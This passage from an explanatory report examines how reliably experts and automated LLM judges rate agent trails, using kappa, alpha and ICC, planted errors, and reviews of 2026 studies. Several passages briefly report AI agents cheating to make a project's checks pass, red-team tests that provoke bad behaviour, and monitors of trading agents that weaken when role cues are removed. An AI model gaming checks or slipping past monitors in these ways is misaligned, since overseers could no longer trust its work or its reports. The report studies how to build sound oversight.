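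The ICC has ten forms, and Koo and Li ask researchers to state which one they used. The choice depends on whether the same experts rate every record, whether the result should apply to other experts, and whether decisions will rest on one expert's score or an average. It also depends on whether a consistent difference in strictness counts as disagreement. If one expert always gives ten points fewer than another, that gap lowers the ICC in the "absolute agreement" form but not in the "consistency" form. An audit with a pass mark needs absolute agreement, because the stricter expert would fail more trails.

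### Missing ratings in AgentStripes

If the auditor leaves "can't tell" answers out of the calculation, agreement may look better than it is.

In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) had a panel of three language-model judges rate 30 public agents from 0 to 3 on 40 capabilities, such as stopping a run when it reaches a limit. A judge abstained if the relevant file might be missing from the material it saw. If fewer than two judges gave an acceptable rating, the capability was marked "unassessed". These results determined each agent's overall level.

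The researchers compared panels that saw the same files, and panels for which the files had usually changed as well.

| Comparison between panels | Same files | Files usually changed |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha where both panels gave a rating | 0.887 | 0.812 |
| Alpha with "unassessed" as a category | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Overall levels that matched | 27 of 30 | 11 of 22 |

Alpha drops partly because the higher figures treat ratings as ordered and give credit for near misses, while the lower ones treat every difference alike. But abstentions clearly mattered too. With the same files, 81 of the 164 differences between panels involved a capability that only one panel had assessed. When the files changed, 116 of the 219 differences did. The higher alphas left out all of these differences, although an unassessed safety capability could change an agent's level.

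All the judges came from one model family, so these figures don't show how well human experts would agree. Studies that rate trails should report alpha both with and without "can't tell" as a category, using the unordered version each time so that the two results differ only in how they treat those answers.

In AgentStripes, too, low alphas had different causes. Alpha was 0.50 for whether an agent could be run at all, but 74 of the 80 ratings were 2 and none was low enough to affect the agent's level. Alpha was 0.22 for whether an agent reported its failures, and agreement on failing ratings was only 0.25, so this low alpha did signal disagreement about a decision that mattered. The judges could identify some shortcomings reliably, as their agreement on failing ratings was 0.88 for whether the agent ran code in isolation.

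### How uncertain a kappa is

A kappa from 100 records is an estimate, and another 100 would give a different value. A simple approximation to its standard error treats expected agreement as fixed:

standard error = √(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / number of records) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the skewed table, the standard error is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 100) / 0.18 = 0.03 / 0.18 = 0.167. The approximate 95% interval is 0.44 ± 1.96 standard errors, or 0.12 to 0.77. A fuller formula that also allows for uncertainty in the share of "yes" answers gives 0.16 to 0.73. Either way, the data are compatible with anything from agreement barely better than chance to fairly strong agreement.

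The balanced table has the same number of records but a much narrower interval, 0.68 to 0.92, because the error of 0.03 is divided by 0.50. By the simple formula, an auditor with skewed answers would need roughly 1,070 records to estimate kappa to within 0.10. Adding faulty records to the sample usually takes less work, but the resulting kappa applies only to the enriched sample.

Results from small groups within a study can be especially misleading. In a separate sample of 100 cases, Dent found 92.0% agreement but a kappa of only 0.306 for the 25 runs longer than 40 turns. The verdicts differed on just two of those runs, so changing one verdict could have changed kappa considerably. Dent's appendix also describes this sample as repeated grading by the same judge, which would make it a test of that judge's consistency.

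These formulas assume that records are independent, but strategy changes from the same run are not, because an expert who misunderstands the payment system may misjudge all of them. Naik and colleagues faced a similar problem with 40 ratings per agent. They used a bootstrap, which recalculates alpha many times on random resamples of the data, and resampled whole agents instead of single ratings. An auditor of trails can similarly resample whole runs.

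### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers often attach verbal labels to these statistics. The most common labels for kappa come from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch, who illustrated their methods with two neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that example. Krippendorff's limits for alpha are stricter, and Koo and Li propose a separate scale for the ICC.

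| Proposed by | Statistic | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | Up to 0.20 slight, 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial, above 0.80 almost perfect |
| Krippendorff | Alpha | At least 0.80 for reliable conclusions, at least 0.667 for tentative ones |
| Koo and Li | ICC | Below 0.50 poor, 0.50–0.75 moderate, 0.75–0.90 good, above 0.90 excellent |

The invented experts' kappa of 0.44 is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale, but their alpha of 0.45 is below Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions. Their AC1 of 0.88 would be "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale, but Vach and Gerke argue against applying that scale to AC1 because AC1 is usually higher than kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also advises against this. Shergadwala nevertheless uses the Landis and Koch labels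 for AC1.

Koo and Li recommend at least 30 varied items and three raters, and they apply their scale's labels to the confidence interval, not to the estimate alone. In their example, an ICC of 0.932 has an interval of 0.879 to 0.965, so they call the reliability "good" to "excellent". By the same approach, the invented experts' kappa would range from "slight" to "substantial", so 100 skewed answers establish little about how far they agree.

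The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* notes that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment, so an auditor can't rely on a general scale to judge whether agreement is sufficient. A kappa of 0.60 might be adequate for choosing records to reread but inadequate for shutting down an agent on one expert's opinion. The auditor should set the required level before collecting ratings, based on the harm a wrong decision would cause.

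### Averaging several experts

If single experts are unreliable, an auditor can average the scores of several. Each score combines a real difference between records with an error specific to the rater. Averaging leaves the real differences intact and, if the errors are independent, divides their variance by the number of raters. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average, where *r* is the reliability of one rater and *k* is the number of raters:

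reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0.30, real differences account for three parts in ten of the variance and errors for the other seven. Averaging the scores of five raters reduces the error to 7 / 5 = 1.4 parts and raises reliability to 3 / (3 + 1.4) = 0.68.

| Number of raters | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 0.79 |
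| 10 | 0.81 |

Reaching a reliability of 0.80 therefore takes about ten raters, and each additional rater helps less than the one before. If a clearer rubric raised the reliability of a single rater to 0.50, four raters would be enough.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an alpha of 0.571 for single grades from 0 to 4, which is below Krippendorff's limits, and an ICC of 0.802 for the average grade from a panel, which Koo and Li would call good. The increase is about what the formula predicts for three raters. The study bases its analyses on panel averages and majority verdicts, so the higher figure is the relevant one for its average grades, but it would be misleading for a system in which only one person grades each answer.

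The formula applies to average scores, not directly to majority votes on "yes" or "no". It also depends on raters making independent errors. Ten experts who have all read the same misleading summary may make the same mistake, and averaging their scores will not remove it.

### Agreement and accuracy

If each record has one right answer, disagreement limits how accurate the experts can be. Whenever the two invented experts disagree, one of them is wrong. They disagree on ten of 100 records, so their average accuracy can't exceed 95%. Agreement, however, doesn't guarantee accuracy. They could both be wrong on the 90 records where they agree, which would make their average accuracy 5%.

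Raters are most likely to make the same error when they rely on the same incomplete evidence. For example, two experts who read only the payment agent's record, which omits the restart, might agree that renewing the certificate fixed the payments.

A judge can also repeat a verdict without a stable basis for it. Shergadwala asked the judges whether performance reviews stayed within 200 words. Across the objective questions on these reviews, verdicts matched more than 99% of the time. But a judge's most common word count for a review appeared in only about 19% of its runs on average. Shergadwala treated 155 and 156 as different counts, so some of the counts may have been close, and the verdict could still have been right. At most one count per review was correct, though, so the consistent verdicts were no evidence that the judge had counted the words, which a program could have done exactly.

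Confirming that the cited evidence exists does not show that a rating is correct. Naik and colleagues' software found 99.0% of the judges' quotations in the files, but nobody had yet checked whether the quotations supported the ratings. To measure accuracy, an auditor needs some records whose correct answers were established independently of the raters, such as trails with deliberately inserted errors. The auditor also has to check the experts' answers even where they all agree.

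## Deciding whether an automated judge's audit is usable

Once experts have rated a sample of trails and settled their disagreements, an auditor can test whether an automated judge could rate the rest. The tests should come in this order:

1. Establish how far the experts agree on their first ratings.
2. Compare the judge with the adjudicated labels, on trails that played no part in writing its prompt or rubric.
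3. Read the defective trails that the judge passed.
4. Plant errors in sound trails and count how many the judge finds.
5. Permit a stated use, for the version of the judge that took the tests.

Expert agreement comes first because it limits what the comparison with labels can show. If the experts barely agree with each other, a low score for the judge could be due to a poor judge or to unreliable labels. Testing the judge on planted errors is worth doing even then, because whoever inserts an error knows the right answer.

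### How unreliable experts limit the judge's score

Suppose a judge and an expert each score the same trails out of 100. Even if both measure exactly the same quality, random errors in either set of scores weaken the correlation between them. The highest correlation to expect is:

ceiling = √(expert reliability × judge reliability)

If the expert's reliability is 0.30 and the judge's is 0.90, the ceiling on the correlation between their scores is √(0.30 × 0.90), or about 0.52. Even a judge that measured the quality perfectly would reach only about 0.55.

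An auditor who observes a correlation of 0.45 could divide it by 0.52 to estimate that the judge would correlate with error-free expert scores at 0.87, provided that the judge and the expert make independent errors. If both give extra points for a neat layout, their correlation will be too high, and the correction will inflate it further. The correction also depends on the estimate of expert reliability, which is often very uncertain.

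Low expert agreement therefore leaves a judge unvalidated, with its accuracy neither confirmed nor refuted. The remedy is to improve the expert ratings, for example by averaging those of ten such experts. This would raise the ceiling on the judge's correlation with the ratings to 0.85, and a correlation of 0.45 would then count against the judge.

### MedSkillAudit and its low baseline

*MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides whether skills for medical research agents are ready for release. The skills cover tasks such as searching the literature and analysing gene data. A program first checks each skill's structure, and an agent based on Claude then runs the skill on several test inputs and scores the results. The final score out of 100 places the skill in one of four levels: Production Ready, Limited Release, Beta Only or Reject. Some faults, such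 as invented citations, lead to rejection whatever the score.

Two experts independently rated 75 skills with the same rubric. The researchers then compared the system with the experts' consensus, which for scores was the average of the two experts' scores.

| Measure | Expert with expert | System with consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation for scores | 0.300 | 0.449 |
| 95% interval | 0.080 to 0.490 | 0.250 to 0.610 |
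| Weighted kappa for release levels | 0.270 | 0.215 |
| Same release level | 37.3% | 29.3% |
| Within one level | 74.7% | 82.7% |

Hou and colleagues argue that the experts' agreement with each other is the most that can realistically be expected of an automated system. They consider a system "a credible surrogate rater" for a first review if its disagreements are consistently about as small as the experts' own.

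The comparison favours the system because an average of two experts contains less random error than one expert's score. A third expert as unreliable as the first two would have an expected intraclass correlation of about 0.36 with their average. That value is well inside the system's interval, so the result doesn't show that the system is better than such an expert. On release levels, which determine what happens to a skill, the system agreed with the consensus less often than the experts agreed with each other.

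The baseline is also so low that a judge could match it without reading any skills. The consensus rating was in the top three levels for 63 of the 75 skills, so a judge that always answered "Limited Release" would be within one level of the consensus for 84.0% of the skills, slightly more than the system. For scores, a judge could give each skill the experts' average for the other 14 skills in its category. The published averages and standard deviations imply that its scores would have an intraclass correlation of about 0.45 with the consensus, the same as the system's.

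That imaginary judge has the advantage of starting from the experts' own averages, and it can't tell a good skill from a bad one in the same category. The system seems able to do so in some categories. Its correlation with the consensus was 0.551 for skills that search and assess evidence and 0.506 for data analysis, although with 15 skills in each category the intervals run from about zero to 0.8. (The abstract attributes the 0.551 to protocol design, where the results table gives 0.232.)

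For academic writing, the correlation was −0.567, so the system tended to score skills higher when experts scored them lower. Hou and colleagues explain that the rubric penalized cautious wording and regular paragraphs as signs of machine-written text, while experts saw them as good scientific style. They also suggest that the system may detect unreliable behaviour that experts miss when they look at a skill's best output. Both explanations are plausible, but the experts had to adjudicate all 15 writing skills, so their ratings can't be used to determine which is right.

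Hou and colleagues also cite the standard deviation of the absolute gaps, which was 9.5 points between the system and the consensus and 12.4 between the experts. This is the wrong measure because it shows how much the gaps vary, not how large they are, so a judge that always scored exactly 30 points too high would have a standard deviation of zero.

The expert ratings also had problems. The experts had no calibration session, and two people shared the role of the first expert. The experts' release levels needed adjudication for 64% of the skills, and this was done by a formula, without discussing the evidence. When the two levels were one step apart, the formula chose the one closer to the experts' weighted average score. When they were further apart, it chose the stricter one.

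The ceiling for this study can't be estimated precisely either. Averaging two experts who each have a reliability of 0.30 gives a combined reliability of 0.46, and if the system's reliability is 0.90, the ceiling is 0.64. But the interval for the experts' reliability allows a ceiling from about 0.37 to 0.77, so the system might be close to the best possible result or well short of it.

Hou and colleagues also write that all 12 skills rejected by the consensus received ratings that would prevent their release. If those ratings came from the system, this would be better evidence than any of the correlations. But it is hard to reconcile with the negative correlation for academic writing, the category that includes five of the 12 skills. The system may still be useful for pointing reviewers to faults they can confirm themselves, such as an empty script folder or invented data presented as real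 results. After the study, the team changed the rubric in version 1.1.0 and has not yet tested that version against experts, so the published agreement applies only to version 1.0.

### Averages can agree when single ratings do not

*Beyond Accuracy* is a better model for comparing an automated judge with experts because it set a criterion in advance. Its agents plan chemistry experiments to work out how a reaction proceeds. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored the agents' reasoning from 0 to 2, and two chemists scored 60 of the same traces, six from each of ten agents.

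The benchmark defined strong agreement as a rank correlation of at least 0.70 between the judge's and an expert's average scores for the agents. It also compared judge-expert agreement with agreement between experts, both on average scores and on single traces, but set no margin for those comparisons.

| Comparison | Predicting results | Designing experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with each expert, agents' averages | 0.86 and 0.92 | 0.58 and 0.82 |
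| Expert with expert, agents' averages | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Judge with each expert, single traces | 0.59 and 0.72 | 0.41 and 0.54 |
| Expert with expert, single traces | 0.65 | 0.73 |

For predicting results, the judge met the criterion with both experts. It also agreed with them on single traces about as well as they agreed with each other. The averages are reliable enough to rank agents, but with a correlation of 0.59 or 0.72, the judge would still get many single traces wrong.

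For designing experiments, the judge met the criterion with only one expert. The experts agreed fairly well with each other on single traces (0.73), so the judge's lower agreement with them (0.41 and 0.54) is some evidence against it, although the intervals overlap. In MedSkillAudit, a similar shortfall would have been impossible to interpret. The experts' agreement on averages (0.60) is much less informative, because it comes from only ten agents and its interval runs from −0.26 to 0.91.

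The study also had few poor traces to test the judge on. Among the 48 traces that neither judging model had written, both models gave only three the lowest score for predicting results, and none the lowest score for experiment design. The experts mostly confirmed the high scores, but that doesn't show that the judge can recognise a bad plan.

Half of the 60 traces had also appeared in an earlier comparison between the judge and one of the researchers. If that comparison led to changes in the judge's instructions, the judge might do better on those traces than on new ones. An auditor can avoid this problem by setting aside some trails for testing before anyone writes the judge's prompt.

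Changing the agent can also make a tested judge unreliable. When the researchers told agents to follow the four reasoning steps that the judge scores, the judge's scores for predicting results rose for all nine agents. Their success at identifying the reaction changed by −5.5 to +4.5 percentage points, and every interval included zero. The experts had rated only traces from the original prompt. An operator who rewrites an agent's prompt to match the rubric should therefore have experts rate some of the new trails before comparing the scores.

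*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) used an automated judge to rate the auditability of written maths solutions, not agent runs. The paper studies how to prevent people from training a model on another model's outputs. Some defences make those outputs less useful for training but also harder to read. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated from 1 to 5 how well a reader could identify each step and check it against the previous step or the problem.

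On 30 traces, the judge's ratings had a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.76 with human ratings and differed from them by 0.40 points on average. Ten of the traces came from a defence that sometimes fills the text with a repeated word, and such garbled traces are easy to tell from clear ones. The paper doesn't report how well the human raters agreed with each other, so there is no baseline for the 0.76. The result supports using the judge to compare how readable traces are under different methods, but it doesn't show whether the judge could tell a well-supported change of strategy from a clearly written mistake.

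A panel of judges can also agree much more on one question than on another. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour from another. Three judges from different model families scored the transcript of each run from 1 to 10. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.63 and 0.75 on the extent of the bad behaviour, but only between −0.04 and 0.15 on how realistic the situation was.

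Slater and colleagues attribute the low agreement on realism to the narrow range of scores, which can lower alpha even when the judges' errors are small. That explanation is reasonable for the sycophancy tests, where average realism scores were all between 8.1 and 8.8. It is less convincing for tests of whether agents cheat to make a project's checks pass, where the averages ranged from 6.3 to 8.6 in the main experiment. Two of the judges ranked those runs fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.68, but the third agreed with neither. In both kinds of test, a single realism score provides little information about a run.

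No humans rated these runs, so even the higher alphas show only that the judges were fairly consistent with each other. The choice of rubric also affected the findings. In a follow-up experiment, giving the first model example code appeared to reduce cheating in three of four pairs of models on the 10-point scale, but the effect on the same runs was not significant with another group's yes-or-no rubric. A test of a judge therefore applies to a particular rubric as well as a particular model.

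### How 94% agreement can hide missed defects

In a hypothetical example, experts examine 100 trails and find ten defective. An automated judge flags four of those ten and none of the other 90.

| | Defective | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the trail | 4 | 0 |
| Judge passes the trail | 6 | 90 |

The automated judge missed six of the ten defects, even though its kappa of 0.55 counts as "moderate" agreement with the experts on the Landis and Koch scale. It agreed with them on 94% of trails, but a judge that passed every trail without reading it would have agreed on 90%.

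All four of the judge's flags were correct, so an operator would be wise to have someone read every flagged trail. But 6 of the 96 trails it passed (6.3%) were defective, compared with 10% of all trails, so a passed trail is only somewhat less likely to be defective than a trail picked at random. The judge that Vineis and colleagues tested had a similar weakness on exhaustiveness.

The 40% detection rate is also very uncertain because it comes from just ten defective trails. Its 95% interval runs from 17% to 69%. If the judge had caught 20 of 50 defective trails, the interval would have been 28% to 54%. Adding sound trails would barely help, because they provide no information about missed defects.

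The auditor should then read the six missed trails. In all six, the record may have left out a step that could explain the outcome, like the restart in the payment run, and the judge may have opened only the steps the record cited. If so, telling the judge to read the whole trace might fix the problem. If the six misses have nothing in common, a new instruction is less likely to help. After any change, the auditor has to test the judge on new trails, because the auditor adjusted it to fit the old ones.

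### Planted errors

A random sample seldom contains 50 defective trails, but a researcher can create them. For example, the record of the payment run includes a statement that the agent did not check for further certificate errors. Replacing it with "certificate errors stopped" produces a false outcome that a judge can detect by reading the trace. The researcher can create other defects by citing a step that doesn't support the change or by deleting a result that counts against it.

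In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used this method on research agents. They had a language model insert one specific error into each run, such as a misread tool result or a claim that the source doesn't support. Two annotators checked that the edited version contained the error, that the original did not, and that the edit had added no other major fault. A judge then scored the two versions separately and succeeded if it gave the original the higher score.

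| Type of error | Pairs | Best judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 140 | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Tool use | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

These rates may overstate how often the judges detected the error. A judge that scored at random and rarely gave ties would succeed about half the time. Ties counted as failures, which probably explains why Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the reasoning errors. To separate detection from luck, an auditor would also need to know how often each judge scored the two versions equally and how often it scored the faulty one higher.

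Judges did better when they scored one step at a time. With a rubric, GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning errors rose from 37.1% for whole runs to 55.7% for single steps, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24.1% to 55.4%. This supports rating each strategy change separately. However, some errors, including shallow reflection and drifting away from the question, were easier to find in the whole run, so a judge rating a single change still needs access to the rest of the trace.

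An automated auditor can do much better on a narrower task, as GPT-5.6-Sol did when it checked altered claims against DiscoveryAgent's trace. It was newer than the models in *Time to REFLECT*, and it had specific claims to verify, whereas those models had to detect that something had lowered the quality of a long run. This suggests that judges should be most dependable on factual questions about a trail, such as whether a cited result appears in the trace.

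*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) uses planted faults to test whether a judge's preferences depend on irrelevant features. The judge chooses between a good answer and a copy damaged by removing sentences or changing numbers, then chooses again with the two in the opposite order. In English, a small Qwen model chose the better answer 81.5% of the time, but its verdict stayed the same after the swap for only 63.0% of pairs. In Swahili, the figures were 66.0% and 48.0%.

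These results come from ten original answers per language and one small model, so they mainly show why the test is useful. KC combines the measures into a reliability score and suggests 0.65 as the minimum for using a judge, but that score can miss a weakness. The formula doesn't penalize a judge for preferring answers padded with repeated sentences until it does so more than half the time, so the rise in this preference from 7.5% in English to 25.0% in Hindi had no effect on the judge's score. An auditor should therefore look at each measure separately.

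KC also defines nine ways to damage an agent's trace, including changing a tool's arguments, inventing a tool call and removing a step, but reports no results for them. Some would need checking before use, because the damage may not make the run worse. For example, removing step 2 of the payment run, where the agent lists recent software releases, would hardly matter, and a judge that found no difference would be right. The research-agent test used two annotators to catch such cases.

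Planted errors can also contain clues that real ones lack. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models monitored trading agents for rule violations. When the researchers removed names that revealed each agent's role, the monitors' F1 scores fell by 8 to 18 points. A researcher who plants errors in trails should therefore match the sound and faulty versions in wording, length and layout. The test should still include natural errors, because a judge could learn to recognise the style of the edits.

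### When more than one answer is defensible

Experts may disagree because the question has more than one reasonable answer. Requiring a judge to match a single adjudicated label would then penalize it for answers that some experts accept. Two approaches published in 2025 try to avoid this.

Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed the alternative annotator test, which checks whether a judge could take the place of one of the human raters. It requires at least three raters and works as follows:

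1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, measure how closely the judge and the omitted rater each match the remaining raters.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the omitted rater, and the share on which that rater does at least as well as the judge.
4. Count a win for the judge if its share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus a set margin.
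5. Repeat this for every rater. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The margin accounts for the savings from using a judge. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the judge would replace experts, whose time is expensive.

The test needs no single correct label, but a low baseline is still a problem. If the experts answered at random, a judge that also answered at random would match the remaining experts as often as the omitted expert did, and with enough items it would pass. MedSkillAudit could not have used the test, because it had only two ratings per skill.

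When defects are rare, a judge can also pass this test without finding any. Suppose three experts correctly rate all 100 trails in the invented example, and a judge approves every trail without reading it. The judge does as well as the omitted expert on the 90 sound trails, so its share is 90% and the expert's is 100%. With 100 trails, the gap of 0.10 is significantly smaller than the margin of 0.2, so the judge passes. An auditor who uses this test should also run it on the defective trails alone.

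Luke Guerdan and colleagues studied "rating indeterminacy", their term for cases where a rater can reasonably interpret the instructions in more than one way and so finds more than one rating correct. They recommend asking raters for every answer they consider defensible instead of forcing them to pick one. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using the fuller answers.

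Letting experts accept more than one answer suits the question of whether a trigger warranted a change of strategy. An expert on payment systems might accept both "yes" and "partly" for the certificate renewal and rule out "no". A judge that answered "partly" would then be right even if the adjudicated label was "yes". But the test gets easier as experts accept more answers, and a judge cannot be wrong on a trail for which they accept every answer. The method also shouldn't apply to factual questions, such as whether step 12 of the trace shows a failure rate of 0.3%, because they have only one right answer.

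### What each result permits

Of the uses for an automated judge, ranking systems requires the least accuracy on individual trails. The judge's averages have to match those of reliable experts, and its errors must not favour one system. For example, a judge that gives long records higher scores would favour the agent that writes the longest ones.

When a judge is used for triage, it decides which trails people read first. False alarms waste reviewers' time, but defects the judge misses may never be found, so people also have to read a random sample of the trails it passed. Ren and colleagues propose limiting an automated auditor of trading agents to triage and drafting findings, with a person signing off on each finding. Their auditor would cite the records behind every finding, be unable to alter those records, and use a different model family from the agent. They have not yet tested the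 design, but they suggest doing so by planting faults and counting how many affected decisions the auditor finds and how many unaffected ones it flags.

Letting a judge settle individual trails without review requires much stronger evidence. To be confident that the judge catches at least 90% of defects, an operator would need to see it catch about 35 out of 35 planted errors. If it caught ten out of ten, the 95% confidence interval would still extend down to 72%. The judge would also need a low rate of false alarms, and the planted errors would have to resemble the defects that occur in practice.

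Audits by some judges, such as the one in the DeReAct comparison, are not usable yet because there is no reported check of those judges against people or known errors. None of the results below justifies relying on a judge's individual verdicts.

| Judge and question | Result | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| MedSkillAudit, readiness for release | Intraclass correlation of 0.449 with experts who agreed at 0.300 | None until more reliable experts have rated the skills |
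| *Beyond Accuracy*, predicting results | 0.86 and 0.92 on averages, 0.59 and 0.72 on single traces | Ranking systems that use the original prompt |
| *Beyond Accuracy*, designing experiments | 0.58 and 0.82 on averages, 0.41 and 0.54 on single traces | None until more experts have rated more agents |
| Allouah and colleagues, auditability of maths solutions | Weighted kappa of 0.76 on 30 traces | Ranking methods by how readable their traces are |
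| Slater and colleagues, bad behaviour | Alpha of 0.63 to 0.75 between judges, no human ratings | Triage for human review |
| Slater and colleagues, realism | Alpha of −0.04 to 0.15 between judges | None |
| *Time to REFLECT*, best judges of whole runs | Original scored higher in 45.7% to 54.5% of pairs | None |
| KC, small Qwen model | Same verdict after a swap for 48.0% to 67.0% of pairs, no results on agent traces | None for trails |
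| Invented judge of 100 trails | Four of ten defects caught, no false alarms | Triage for human review, with a sample of the passed trails |
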